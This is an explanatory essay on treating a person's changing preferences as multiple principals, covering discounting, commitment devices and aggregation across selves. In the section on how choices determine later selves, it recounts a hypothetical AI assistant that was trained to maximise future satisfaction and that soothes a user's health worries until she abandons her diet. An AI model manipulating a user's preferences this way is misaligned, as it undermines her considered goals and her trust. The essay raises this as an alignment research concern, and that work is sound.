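# A person's successive preference states as multiple principals

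## One person over time, seen as several parties

Multiple-self models treat one person at different times as a group of parties, each with its own preferences about how that person's life should go. Economists have used such models since the 1950s to explain why people abandon their own plans, and why some pay to restrict their future choices. Philosophers have used them to ask whose preferences should count when a decision will mostly affect a later, changed version of the person making it. More recently, AI researchers have faced the same question in designing software that acts for one person over a long period.

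*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives an example in which Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard this and help her order fast food. Both instructions come from Alice, and she gave the first because she expected to make requests like the second. Obeying the new instruction would make the old one pointless, but obeying the old one would override a competent adult because of what she used to want.

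### The terms

A *preference state* is everything that determines how a person ranks outcomes at a given time. A *self* is the person at one time, or for as long as one preference state lasts. The term makes no claim about personal identity. Alice is the same woman when she gives her first instruction and when she asks for a burger, but she can be a different self each time. A *principal* is a party on whose behalf an agent acts, as a client is the principal of a lawyer. Treating Alice's selves as principals means that her assistant works for at least two parties who disagree. People also act as agents for their own later selves. Anyone who signs a pension contract at thirty is acting for the self who will draw the pension at seventy.

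A *utility function* represents a preference state by assigning a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that the self values more. In the standard theory, the value of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability given the act. The best act is the one with the highest sum.

The numbers in a utility function carry less information than they seem to. Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018) gives the example of a learner driver who assigns 8 to practising and passing the test, and 2 to neither practising nor passing. If we double every number and add 1, these become 17 and 5. The new function ranks every outcome and gamble as the old one did, so it describes the driver equally well. In general, any function U′ = aU + b, with a greater than zero, is as good as U. Similarly, 20°C looks like twice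 10°C, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68° and 50°. We therefore can't meaningfully say that the driver values one outcome four times as much as another, but we can say that she values it more, or that one gap between outcomes is twice as large as another, because those relations stay the same when the scale changes.

Adding the utilities of two selves is meaningless without a common scale. Suppose the earlier Alice assigns 10 to a healthy dinner and 0 to fast food, while the later Alice assigns 0 and 6. The healthy dinner wins by 10 to 6. Doubling the later Alice's numbers leaves her preferences unchanged, but fast food then wins by 12 to 10. Neither Alice's preferences alone can determine the common scale. Economists have long had this problem when comparing the utilities of different people, and it is just as serious between the selves of one person.

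### Belief, nearness and value

People reverse their choices for several reasons, and not every reversal sets one self against another.

Someone who leaves home without an umbrella, hears a forecast of rain and goes back for it has changed her beliefs but not how she ranks staying dry against walking unencumbered. Pettigrew argues that such changes raise no question of fairness between selves, because all the selves want their beliefs to be true, and the present self can treat what it knows of the others' beliefs as evidence. He compares two groups in which one member must decide for everyone. In the first, the members differ only in their beliefs, so the decider can collect everyone's opinions, revise her own and act. A member may think she weighed the evidence badly, but he cannot complain that she ignored his interests. In the second, the members differ in what they value, and a member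 can make that complaint if she consults only her own values. Later beliefs are not always better, however. A man who has just swallowed hallucinogenic mushrooms may know that in ten minutes he will be confident that he is floating in outer space, but that gives him no reason to believe it now.

In other cases an outcome has simply come *nearer*. The economist Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considers how much he cares about drinking champagne next 26 September. Part of the weight may rest on the date, which is his birthday and stays so as the months pass. Part may rest on how far off it is, and that part can grow as the day approaches. A more ordinary case is the smoker who decides on Thursday to give up on Monday. On Thursday she ranks a Monday without cigarettes above a Monday with them. On Monday she ranks them the other way round, and plans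 to give up next week. She has learnt nothing new about tobacco, and in one sense her attitude has not moved at all, since on both days she wants to smoke now and stop soon. What has happened is that Monday has become now. (Not every way of discounting the future leads to such reversals; Strotz's model picks out the ones that do.)

Another kind of change is a change of *value*, in which a person comes to rank higher what she used to rank lower, and neither new information nor the passage of time explains it. Pettigrew's example is parenthood. While deciding whether to adopt a child, he watched friends become parents and noticed that some of them, who had ranked time with a child below time with friends, ranked it above once the child arrived, though they liked their friends as much as ever.

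A change of taste can look like a change of value when it is not. Pettigrew imagines a man who enjoys lemon sorbet on Monday and dark chocolate ice cream on Friday, and who must order on Monday for delivery on Friday. He should order chocolate, and his selves don't disagree about this, because even on Monday he prefers chocolate on Friday to lemon on Friday. He values the pleasure of eating throughout the week, and only the flavour that provides it changes. Many apparent conflicts between selves disappear in this way once we specify when each outcome occurs. The new parent's case is harder to resolve like this, because it is hard to say what the parent has valued all along, unless it is merely getting whatever one happens to prefer.

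Alice could have changed her instruction for any of three reasons. Her doctor may have told her that the original diagnosis was wrong, in which case the first instruction rested on a mistake and the earlier Alice would probably withdraw it herself. She may be hungry and the restaurant may be across the street, which is the situation she gave the instruction to guard against. Or she may have come, after some thought, to care less about a long life and more about an enjoyable one. She might type the same words to the assistant in all three cases, but only in the last two do her earlier and later selves rank the same dinner on the same evening differently.

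### How selves differ from separate people

If Alice's selves are parties with conflicting interests, it is natural to apply methods that economists and political theorists devised for groups of people, such as voting rules, bargaining and weighing one person's gain against another's loss. Much of the literature does this, although a person's selves are an unusual kind of group.

Only the present self can act. Strotz compares this to a family of brothers who share an estate. Each cares about his own utility and, to varying degrees, about that of the others. The oldest living brother divides each year's proceeds, and each year the oldest dies and the next takes over. The head of the family knows that his successor may not share his favourites, so he may set up an irrevocable trust or give his favourites extra while he still can. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), a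 short restatement of Pettigrew's view, the present self likewise decides for the whole collection of selves and then hands the power on. Later selves cannot veto a decision before the present self makes it, and earlier selves can enforce their own decisions only through a device they left in place, as Alice tried to do with her instruction.

The selves also never meet. An article on the economist Thomas Schelling in Partisan Review (1984) observed that negotiation, which settles many disputes between people, is especially difficult for parties who exist only one after another. Two flatmates who disagree about dinner can trade concessions, but nobody can ask the earlier Alice whether she meant her instruction to cover birthdays, or what she would accept in return for one burger a month. The later Alice remembers her, but has a stake in how the instruction is read.

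Pettigrew points out that selves should be easier to deal with than voters in one respect. Voters who know the voting rule can misstate their preferences to get a better result, whereas a theory of changing selves combines the preferences the selves actually have. This helps an assistant less, because it has to rely on what Alice tells it, and if she expects her resolve to weaken, she has a reason to overstate what she wants. She might say "any" unhealthy food when she would have been content with most.

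The most consequential difference is that a person's choices help determine which later selves will exist, whereas the voters in an election are normally settled before the result. Pettigrew's character Aneri must choose between training as a police officer and working as a conservation officer. She currently values conformity only a little more than self-direction, and with those values she would find police work frustrating. But she knows that people tend to adopt values that suit their jobs, and that as a police officer she would probably come to value conformity much more. Police work would then suit her slightly better than conservation work would suit her with her current values. The contented police officer is a self with preferences like any other, but she will exist only if Aneri takes the job. Aneri therefore cannot first list the selves who have a stake in the decision and then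 add up their interests, because the list depends on what she decides.

An agent that acts for someone else can have the same effect on that person, and its design may give it a reason to do so. Carroll and colleagues continue Alice's story by supposing that developers trained her assistant to maximise her future satisfaction. During training, soothing her worries about her health produced more satisfaction than nagging her about vegetables. So the assistant soothes her, she goes back to eating badly, and in the end she is sincerely content. The final Alice approves of everything the assistant did, but the initial Alice would have been horrified and called it manipulation. A rule based only on whether the person ends up satisfied cannot take the initial Alice's objection into account.

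### Where the idea comes from

The idea that a person is less unified than she seems is old. Pettigrew mentions David Hume and, on a disputed reading, the Buddhist doctrine of no-self. The use of this idea to analyse decisions goes back to Strotz, who wrote that the individual over time is "an infinity of individuals". Economists often defend free choice by saying that consumers are the best judges of their own interests. Strotz thought this principle lost its meaning once a person's judgements at different dates conflicted, since someone must then say at which date the consumer is sovereign.

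Schelling came to the subject from international conflict. *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self* (Fontaine, 2024) traces how he applied bargaining tactics to self-control in the 1970s, when he served on a US National Academy of Sciences committee on substance abuse and habitual behaviour. One of his bargaining examples was a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants to convince the seller that he will not go above $16,000. If the buyer can make an enforceable bet with a third party that he forfeits $5,000 should he pay more, his claim becomes true and he defeats the seller. In *Egonomics, or the art of self-management* (Schelling, 1978), the opponent is part of the same person. Some smokers carry no cigarettes, so that the self who craves one must go to the greater trouble of begging for it. Schelling described such people as behaving like two people in a contest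 for control. His two selves alternate, unlike Strotz's, each of which exists for one moment and never returns. The wayward self therefore needs to win only occasionally to spoil the other's plans.

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) made changes of value central to the discussion. In one of his cases, a young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals expects to inherit land and to grow more conservative. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants, revocable only with his wife's consent, and makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. She is in the same position as Alice's assistant. Pettigrew's 2019 book came closer to a general rule. It treats the person as a group of past, present and possible future selves, and combines their utilities in a weighted average. Carroll and colleagues then extended the problem to AI systems, with a formal model in which the system's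 actions can change the preferences it is supposed to serve.

This history raises three questions. The oldest is how selves who disagree will behave, and what the present self can do about later ones. Another is how to combine the selves' interests fairly when they have no common scale and cannot negotiate. The hardest is what to do when the choice determines which selves will exist to be satisfied.

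## Does a preference state have claims of its own?

A chooser needs a rule for combining her selves' interests only if those selves have some claim on her. Bricker (1980), in *Prudence*, describes a man who sets goals in his youth and attains them all, then looks back in old age with disgust and believes he wasted his early years. The life went well by the young man's standards but badly by the old man's. Bricker accepts neither verdict as a judgement on the whole life. He thinks a theory of prudence must merge the earlier and later selves' preference rankings into a single one, even if the man never held that ranking.

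The argument for merging a person's successive preference states has three premises. First, people's values change over their lives, not just their beliefs or circumstances. Second, the person at any one time lacks the authority to settle which values count for the whole life. Third, the person at each time has a claim, based on the values held then, on decisions that affect that life, much as each member of a family has a claim on how the family spends its money. If all three are true, someone who decides by only one preference state neglects the claims based on the others.

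### Whether values change at all

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and keep looking for changes in prices or incomes to explain changes in behaviour. In one of their examples, a listener wants more good music the more of it she hears. Stigler and Becker explain this with a fixed utility function, U(M, Z), rather than with the usual claim that her taste has grown. M is music appreciation, and Z is everything else she consumes. She produces appreciation from her time and her skill as a listener. Each hour of listening adds to the skill, which they call a form of consumption capital. Appreciation then takes less time to produce, so she consumes more of it. Heroin use reduces the capital, so the same euphoria later takes more of the drug to produce. A user whose demand for euphoria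 falls only slightly in response will take more heroin while enjoying less euphoria.

Stigler and Becker say that their hypothesis can't be proved directly and that economists should judge it by its results. That standard is reasonable for predicting what people buy, but it is less helpful to someone choosing on another person's behalf. An economist with enough freedom to add hidden skills and costs can fit a stable utility function to almost any change in a person's behavior, so a good fit doesn't show that the person still cares about what she used to care about.

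Pettigrew examines the Unchanging Utility Solution, his name for a version of the idea meant to guide choice. A pension scheme offers his character Erik a trip to a white-knuckle theme park at the age of ninety, if he lives that long, for an extra £50 this month. Erik would love the trip now but would probably not enjoy it at ninety, so he should decline. As with the lemon sorbet, his selves needn't disagree. He values bodily pleasure at both ages, but the rides will no longer give it to him at ninety. Bricker makes a similar point about desires that are conditional on their own persistence. A diner wants to have dessert after a huge meal, but only if he will still want it then. He won't, so even now he doesn't prefer the future in which it arrives. Bricker's example of a desire without this condition is a writer's passion for posthumous fame.

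The solution runs into trouble with Aneri, whose values would shift towards conformity if she joined the police. As with the new parent, the only thing she seems to value throughout is getting whatever she prefers at the time. The value of her life is then the sum of how far each moment satisfies the preferences she has at that moment. Pettigrew objects that this formula ignores her present values. Under it, anyone should accept any transformation, however drastic, if the resulting person would be even slightly better satisfied.

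He also tests the formula on Chinara, who is thinking of writing a novel. While writing, she would badly want to have finished a book but would care little for the process. Once she had finished, she would no longer care about having done so. She would never get what she wanted while she still wanted it, so the formula assigns no value to her writing the novel. Yet it seems rational to work towards something you value on every day that you work. One could repair the formula by letting the self at each moment evaluate the whole life instead of that moment alone. Pettigrew accepts the repaired version because it is a special case of his own proposal, a plain sum of the utilities that changing selves assign, though the formula was meant to do without changing selves.

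### Temptation without a second self

*Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001) explains why people restrict their own options by describing one person whose preferences don't change, although this behaviour seems to be better evidence of several selves, with an earlier one guarding against a later one. In the morning she prefers a vegetarian lunch to a hamburger, and she knows that at noon she will crave the hamburger. Gul and Pesendorfer give her preferences over *menus*, the sets of dishes from which she will later choose. She may rank the menu with only the vegetarian dish first, the menu with both dishes second, and the menu with only the hamburger last. A standard chooser who prefers the vegetarian dish would be indifferent between the first two menus, since she would order the same dish from either. The person in the example is worse off with both dishes on the menu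 because resisting the hamburger takes self-control.

The value of a menu A in their model is

U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

where x and y each range over the dishes on the menu. The function u measures how good a dish is when there is nothing to resist, and v measures how tempting it is. She orders the dish with the highest u + v. The cost of self-control is the difference between v for the most tempting dish and v for the dish she orders.

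Suppose the vegetarian dish has u = 10 and v = 0, and the hamburger has u = 4 and v = 3. A menu with only the vegetarian dish is worth 10, and one with only the hamburger is worth 4. When both are available, she orders the vegetarian dish because its u + v is 10 and the hamburger's is 7, but the menu is worth only 10 − 3 = 7. She would pay to have the hamburger removed even though she isn't going to eat it. If the hamburger's v rises to 8, she orders it because its u + v is now 12, and the menu is worth 12 − 8 = 4, the same as a menu with only the hamburger.

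The difference from Strotz's model matters most when we ask who gains from taking the hamburger away. For Gul and Pesendorfer's single chooser, removing it is a clear improvement. But if the morning and lunchtime selves are separate parties, removing it helps one and thwarts the other, so it is never a clear improvement. Gul and Pesendorfer (2002), in *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice*, add that a planner who insisted on benefiting every self would block policies that the person would choose for herself.

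The model assumes an axiom called Set Betweenness, which says that if she likes menu A at least as much as menu B, she ranks the combined menu no higher than A and no lower than B. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that this excludes temptations that accumulate as a menu grows, and some that occur at random. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini argue in *Temptation Driven Preferences* that it rules out plausible kinds of temptation, some of which may matter in applications.

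The model has a more basic difficulty with changes of value. It identifies an option as a temptation if the person would rather not have it later. Parfit's young nobleman would rather not be able to keep his land later, so his later conservative wish to keep it would count as a temptation too. But the dispute is about whether his youthful ranking should have the authority to settle that. Gul and Pesendorfer do show that a taste for commitment does not by itself establish that a person has several selves. The case for aggregation has to rest on people like the nobleman and the new parent, who may endorse their later values without any sense of giving in.

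### Whether one time has authority

If values do change but one set is correct, a person's values at any time could be her best estimate of the correct ones, and a change in them would be a change of belief. Pettigrew calls this the One True Utility Solution. His character Effie, aged twenty, is considering the army. She thinks it equally likely that a soldier's life is worth 9 and that it is worth 1, while civilian life is worth 5 in either case. Soldiering is therefore worth 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 1 = 5 to her. By thirty she will be 90 per cent confident of one hypothesis or the other, and will value soldiering at 8.2 or 1.8. She now considers these two outcomes equally likely, and their average is again 5. Her present estimate already takes her possible later opinions into account, so she doesn't need to combine it with them.

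This works less neatly when a person can foresee which way the change will go. Fernando, another of Pettigrew's characters, can bind himself now to give a tenth of his pension to charity, but he knows that when he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. If he trusts his later opinion, he should adopt it today. If he distrusts it, he has no more reason to follow it than the man who ate the mushrooms has for believing that he is in outer space. Pettigrew grants that the view could in principle handle every case, but he rejects it because it assumes an implausibly strong objectivism. Besides ranking kindness above cruelty, the view must supply the correct relative weights of conformity and self-direction, or Aneri still won't know what to do.

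A weaker objectivism is easier to defend. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, imagines Fernanda, who now wants to spend a tenth of her retirement savings on quirky portraits but knows she will later prefer to give that money to charity. Burri thinks it reasonable to give the retired Fernanda's values more weight because they are morally superior. Her present values may still count for something, so aggregation is still needed, but preference states no longer all have equal standing.

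One can also reject the premise by holding that a rational agent acts on the values she has when she acts. Bricker describes such an agent as choosing whatever belongs to the life she currently ranks highest among those still open to her. Like the eldest brother in Strotz's family, she may care a good deal about what her successors want, but their wishes count only as far as she cares about them. If the young nobleman has no sympathy for the landowner he will become, the landowner's wishes count for nothing. One argument for this view is that a person who promotes a value she doesn't share is working for something she thinks is not worth having. Against this view, we often think that other people's wishes limit what we may do to them, whether or not we share their values. That objection works only if a later self is relevantly like another person.

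In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit argued that someone who calls it arbitrary to favour the present over the rest of her life must explain why it is not just as arbitrary to favour her own life over the lives of others. She will probably answer that her later selves are *her* and strangers are not. But then the argument for aggregation works only if the selves are close enough that she owes them more than she owes a stranger, yet distinct enough for each to have a claim against her.

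### Whether one self can have a claim against another

In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, Korsgaard (1989) argues that a person's successive selves are not distinct enough to have claims of their own. She was answering Parfit, who held that a person's existence consists only in a brain, a body and a series of related physical and mental events. Korsgaard is willing to grant this, because she thinks the unity of a person is practical. If the two halves of your brain disagreed about what to do and each sent its own orders to your limbs, neither would get anything done until they settled on one course, because they share one body. She concludes that you are a single agent at any moment because you must act.

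Korsgaard extends this to unity over time because careers and friendships take years, and even habits of health make sense only for someone who expects to go on living. She writes, "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead." Someone who chooses a career already identifies with the person who will pursue it. Korsgaard concludes that when we regard a person as an agent, the idea of a merely present self has no clear content. If so, it is misleading to ask why the present self should cooperate with later ones, because the question assumes that the present self already has reasons independent of theirs.

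The philosopher Michael Bratman reached a related conclusion from the way people use plans. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he argued that an intention is more than a strong desire. Someone who decides in spring to spend August in Rome hasn't yet chosen a flight or a hotel, but she now has a reason to look for them and to turn down a job in Oslo that month. The decision can guide her in this way only if she doesn't reopen it whenever her mood changes. By August she normally regards the plan as her own, not as a request from an earlier party. In later work on temptation, Bratman gave weight to whether the planner will be glad at the end that she kept to her plan. This can give her a reason to refuse another glass of wine, with no need to weigh the preferences of her different selves against each other.

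Both accounts explain why a person needs a settled way of resolving her conflicts, but neither settles how much influence her former or future values should have in it. Korsgaard compares a person to a political state, whose citizens become one agent by adopting procedures for settling disputes. But the citizens keep their separate interests, and the constitution may give each of them a vote. A person could likewise be one agent and still decide by a rule that weighs her successive preference states. Plans also do least to unify a person when their purpose no longer appeals to her. For example, a nobleman who has sincerely abandoned socialism may never be glad that he gave away the land.

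Korsgaard gives a reason for treating preference states differently depending on how they arose. She thinks that even drastic change can preserve what matters in identity if the person causes it herself, but not if wholly external forces cause it. Alice might come to care less about a long life because she has thought about it, or because her assistant has soothed her. Her preferences could end up the same either way, but on Korsgaard's view only the first change would clearly be her own.

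A further objection concerns compensation. A student who endures a miserable year of study and benefits from it at forty is compensated for her misery. If she endures the year so that her sister can benefit, she isn't. John Rawls relied on this difference in objecting to utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total welfare. A gain to one person, however large, doesn't cancel a loss to another. Within one life, a gain at one time does seem able to cancel a loss at another, in which case no self has grounds to complain of unfair treatment. But this objection challenges only each self's right to a fair share, and every self's gains and losses still count towards the total.

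Parfit replied that compensation depends on psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and lasting character traits, which hold to different degrees and usually weaken over time. (He used the same weakening to defend caring less about one's distant future.) If a child suffers for the sake of the middle-aged man he will become, and very little connects the two, the benefit goes to someone who is in important respects almost another person. Parfit therefore thought that principles of fair distribution might apply within a life as well as between lives. He also thought they might matter less in both cases, since the boundaries between people are less deep than we suppose.

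A change in values raises a problem that even strong psychological connections would not remove. The student wants a good career at twenty and still wants one at forty, so she can regard the career as compensation for her misery. The young nobleman wants the peasants to have the land. If he fails and keeps the estate, his older self may remember everything about him and be delighted with the property, but the young man would have counted that delight as part of the loss.

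Dennis McKerlie, a philosopher who worked on equality between age groups, defended concern for distribution within a life without relying on weak connections. He accepted that the same person lives the whole life, but denied that only lifetime totals matter. In one of his examples, lords and peasants change places halfway through their lives. Everyone has the same lifetime total, but the inequality at each time still seems objectionable. McKerlie came to favour giving priority to people who are badly off at a particular time, even if they have been happy at others. Relieving misery in old age may then matter more than adding an equal benefit to a pleasant youth. One can reply that relieving misery is usually the larger benefit, which would explain the intuition without a priority principle. Testing McKerlie's view requires comparing benefits of equal size, and it is hard to be confident that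 they are equal. His view also concerns how well someone fares at different times, which can vary greatly while her preference state stays the same.

A preference state's claims need not be weights in a total. Viganò (2023), in *Moral Choices for Our Future Selves*, argues that the present self has more power than later ones only because she comes first, and that this gives her no greater entitlement. The present self must therefore leave later selves the means, including health, education and income, to pursue whatever values they turn out to hold. A young athlete may train for a professional career, but she must also get an education that would let her take up another. She doesn't have to predict her later values or find a common scale for them. This duty mostly protects later selves, though. On Viganò's account, a later self whose core principles have changed may abandon an earlier self's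 projects, so the young man in Bricker's example gains little from it.

### Counting the selves

If we give each self a weight in a total, we must decide how many selves there are. We could count one for every moment of a life, or one for each distinct preference state.

Imagine a woman deciding whether to leave her money to a music school or a laboratory. For thirty years she cared more about music, and for the last ten she has cared more about science. Assume we have somehow put her utilities on a common scale.

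| Preference state | Years held | Music school | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 30 | 6 | 4 |
| Later | 10 | 2 | 7 |

The music school wins by 200 to 190 if every year counts as a self, but the laboratory wins by 11 to 8 if each preference state counts once. If the selves merely vote, counting years gives the music school a majority of 30 to 10, while counting states gives a tie.

If we count states, changes of value that are irrelevant to a decision can alter its outcome, because any change of value begins a new preference state. Suppose that during the first thirty years the woman twice changed her mind about whether city life was better than country life, while her views on music and science stayed the same. She then had three preference states in that period and one afterwards. The totals become 20 for the music school and 19 for the laboratory, so the music school gets the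 money because she changed her mind about where to live. We could ignore irrelevant changes, but values often drift gradually, and we would still have to say how much drift makes a new state.

Counting by time avoids this problem, because it doesn't matter where one state ends and the next begins. The repaired formula for Chinara counts by time, since it adds up the value that each moment's self assigns to the whole life. This method suits experiences such as pain, which is plainly worse when it lasts twice as long. It is less obvious that an opinion about a bequest deserves three times the weight because its holder kept it three times as long. A citizen who has supported the same party for forty years has one vote, the same as one who joined last week. A weighted average could correct for duration by giving each year of a long-held value less weight, but that correction would need a justification.

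## Naive and sophisticated choosers

Later selves affect a decision even if they have no claims, because they will act on their own preferences. If the woman with money to leave makes a will in favour of the music school, a later self who prefers the laboratory can write another. When each self pursues only its own ranking, how the series behaves depends on what each self expects later ones to do and whether it can stop them.

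### Strotz's problem and his two remedies

Strotz considered a consumer who plans how best to spread a fixed stock of goods over the time until a known date, when it must be used up. When he reconsiders the plan later, he may no longer want to follow it, even if his tastes and means are as he expected. Strotz proved that the consumer will always still want to follow his plan only if he discounts the future at a constant rate. Each further year of delay then reduces the weight of a pleasure by the same proportion, so the weight of 1958 relative to 1957 is the same in 1956 as it is in 1957. With any other discount function, some of these relative weights change as the dates approach.

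Constant discounting fits badly with everyday impatience. If someone values a pleasure tomorrow at 99 per cent of the same pleasure today, then at a constant rate they would value it a year from now at 0.99³⁶⁵ of its present worth, or about 2.6 per cent. This calculation comes from *Behavioural Economics*, a set of lecture slides. Many people would rather have a treat today than tomorrow, but few discount next year's pleasures so heavily.

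A consumer who overlooks the problem keeps making plans and dropping them, and Strotz called him a spendthrift. One who sees it has two remedies. *Precommitment* means removing later options or attaching a penalty to them. Strotz's examples include Christmas clubs, which are low-return savings schemes, and his own decision to take his salary over twelve months instead of nine, giving up interest he could have used. Someone who cannot bind himself can use *consistent planning*, which means rejecting every plan that a later self would abandon and choosing the best one left.

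Strotz thought that people would always prefer to precommit if they knew their future wants and opportunities, and he wondered why they didn't do it more often. His answer was that people who are uncertain about either will give something up to keep their options open.

### Present bias

Most economists who study the problem now use a formula with two parameters. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced it in 1968 to describe generations that care more about their own consumption than about their descendants', and David Laibson applied it in the 1990s to one person's saving. The self at time *t* ranks courses of action by

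U_t = u_t + β(δu_{t+1} + δ²u_{t+2} + δ³u_{t+3} + …).

Here u_t measures how well things go at time *t* alone. The factor δ applies once for each period of delay, which gives constant-rate discounting. The factor β applies equally to all future periods. If β is 1, the person is time-consistent, and if it is lower, she has a present bias.

O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, describe a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. In February, β reduces the weight of both dates equally, so with δ at 1 a person prefers the seven hours. On 1 April she compares 7 with 8β, and puts the work off if β is below 7/8. Because present bias doesn't affect how she compares two future dates, she can make a patient plan and then fail to follow it when the first date arrives.

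Her choice also depends on what she expects her later selves to do. A naive chooser expects them to carry out the plan that looks best to her now. A sophisticated chooser predicts their decisions correctly. She can do this by working out the last self's decision first, since no later decision affects it, and then each earlier self's decision in turn, back to the present. Game theorists call this *backward induction*. The resulting plan is an intrapersonal equilibrium because no self wants to depart from it, given what the later ones will do.

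Foresight doesn't always change behaviour. Suppose a woman has £12,000 to spend over three years and earns no interest. Her utility in each year is the logarithm of what she spends, β is ½ and δ is 1. In the first year she wants to spend £6,000 that year and £3,000 in each of the next two. But in the second year she will want to spend £4,000 of the remaining £6,000. If she is sophisticated, she foresees this and still spends £6,000 in the first year, as a naive chooser would. Knowing that her next self will overspend gives her a reason to leave less, because some of the money will be badly used, and a reason to leave more, because her third-year self will be short of money. With logarithmic utility these reasons exactly cancel. O'Donoghue and Rabin trace this result to Pollak. They add that sophisticates save more than naifs if utility is more sharply curved than the logarithm, and less if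 it is flatter.

The two choosers would still respond differently to an offer of a locked account. The sophisticate would pay to reserve £3,000 for the third year, while the naif would think the lock unnecessary. Selden and Wei, in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, identify stricter conditions under which naive and sophisticated choosers with changing tastes make the same plan and never revise it. People who don't meet such conditions may be open to a *Dutch book*, a series of trades that they accept one at a time but that together guarantee them a loss.

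### When foresight helps and when it hurts

O'Donoghue and Rabin's two main examples use a cinema that shows a mediocre film this Saturday, then a good one, a great one and the best one over the next three Saturdays. Watching them is worth 3, 5, 8 and 13, respectively. Everyone in both examples has a β of ½ and a δ of 1, except a time-consistent person included for comparison.

In one example, you must write a report on one of the four Saturdays and miss that week's film. The report brings the same reward later whenever you write it, so only the cost matters. A time-consistent person writes it in week 1, at a cost of 3. The others compare the cost of writing it now with half the cost they expect to pay if they wait:

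| Week | Cost now | Naif's expected cost of waiting | Sophisticate's expected cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 (will write in week 2): waits | 2.5 (will write in week 2): waits |
| 2 | 5 | 4 (will write in week 3): waits | 6.5 (will write in week 4): writes |
| 3 | 8 | 6.5 (will write in week 4): waits | 6.5 (will write in week 4): would wait |
| 4 | 13 | has to write | would have to write |

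Every week, the naif mistakenly expects to write the report on the following Saturday, and she ends up missing the best film. The sophisticate writes it in week 2 because she knows that her week-3 self would not, so putting it off would mean writing it in week 4. She can safely see the mediocre film in week 1 because she knows that her week-2 self will write the report.

In the other example, you have a ticket for one film and no money for another. The reward is now immediate. A time-consistent person waits for the best film in week 4. The others compare the value of going now with half the value of the film they expect to see if they wait:

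| Week | Value now | Naif's expected value of waiting | Sophisticate's expected value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6.5 (will go in week 4): waits | 2.5 (will go in week 2): goes |
| 2 | 5 | 6.5 (will go in week 4): waits | 4 (will go in week 3): would go |
| 3 | 8 | 6.5 (will go in week 4): goes | 6.5 (will go in week 4): would go |
| 4 | 13 | would have gone | would have to go |

The naif holds out until week 3, then gives in and sees the great film. The sophisticate sees the mediocre one in week 1. She knows that her week-3 self would not wait for the best film, so her week-2 self could expect nothing better than the great one and would settle for the good one. Her week-1 self therefore has only the good film to wait for, which is not enough to make her wait.

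In both examples, waiting looks worse to the sophisticate because, unlike the naif, she expects her later selves to behave badly. This pessimism corrects a tendency to wait too long but worsens a tendency to act too soon. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that, for a task done exactly once, a sophisticate never acts later than a naif with the same preferences.

A sophisticate may even act before a time-consistent person would. Suppose each must write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday. The paper brings a later reward of 12 if written on Friday and 18 if written on either of the other days, while the sport missed is worth 3, 8 and 13. The time-consistent person gains 9, 10 or 5, so she writes on Saturday. The sophisticate gives future gains and losses half weight, and she knows that on Saturday she would put the paper off until Sunday. On Friday, she values writing on Sunday at half of 5, or 2.5,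 and writing that night at half of 12, minus 3, which is 3. She therefore writes on Friday, despite her bias towards putting things off.

A small bias can also do great damage when it affects repeated choices. For example, a naif with a β of 0.9 may face a chore that takes 10 per cent more effort each week. Every week, she sees next week's effort as 0.9 × 1.1, or 99 per cent, of today's, so she puts the chore off. After a year it takes more than a hundred times the original effort. A sophisticate would wait one week at most, because she would see the effort after two weeks as 0.9 × 1.21, or about 109 per cent, of today's. When rewards are immediate, the sophisticate's small losses can accumulate instead, because each self expects the next one to give in and so gives in a little sooner.

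These results depend on there being only one task. Suppose films are worth 6, 11 and 21 over three weeks, again with a β of ½. A sophisticate with one ticket uses it in week 1, because if she waited she would use it in week 2, which is worth only 5.5 to her now. With two tickets she skips week 1. If she used one then, she would use the other in week 2, for a total of 6 + 5.5 = 11.5. If she keeps both, she has to use them in weeks 2 and 3, which is worth half of 32, or 16, so the extra ticket acts as a commitment device. If the tickets were money, she would spend a single pound at once but save both if she had two.

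### Partial awareness

People can expect some present bias in their later selves and still underestimate it. O'Donoghue and Rabin later modelled this with a third parameter, β̂ (beta-hat), the value of β that a person expects her later selves to have. A sophisticate's β̂ equals her β, a naif's is 1, and a partly naive person's is between her β and 1.

A person who is partly aware of her bias may do no better than one who is unaware of it. Suppose the report-writer has a β of ½ but believes that her later selves will have a β of 0.7. In week 2 she expects her week-3 self to compare 8 with 0.7 × 13 = 9.1 and write the report. She therefore compares 5 now with half of 8, and waits. In week 3 her actual β makes her wait again, and she writes the report in week 4, as she would if she were unaware of her bias. If she believed that her later selves had a β of 0.6, she would expect her week-3 self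 to compare 8 with 7.8 and wait, so she would write the report in week 2, as a sophisticate would. The believed β at which her behavior changes is 8/13, or about 0.62.

The same threshold applies to the person with the cinema ticket, but in her case the error helps. With a β̂ of 0.7 she waits until week 3, and with 0.6 she goes in week 1. Making someone slightly more realistic about herself may therefore leave her choices unchanged, or make them much better or much worse.

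### When the choice changes the values

The film-goers' values stay the same, and only the nearness of each film changes. Peter Hammond's *Changing Tastes and Coherent Dynamic Choice* (1976) describes a potential addict whose own act changes his values. Before trying a drug, he would most like to try it and then stop. His second choice is never to try it, and his last is to become addicted. Once he has tried it, he will prefer addiction to stopping.

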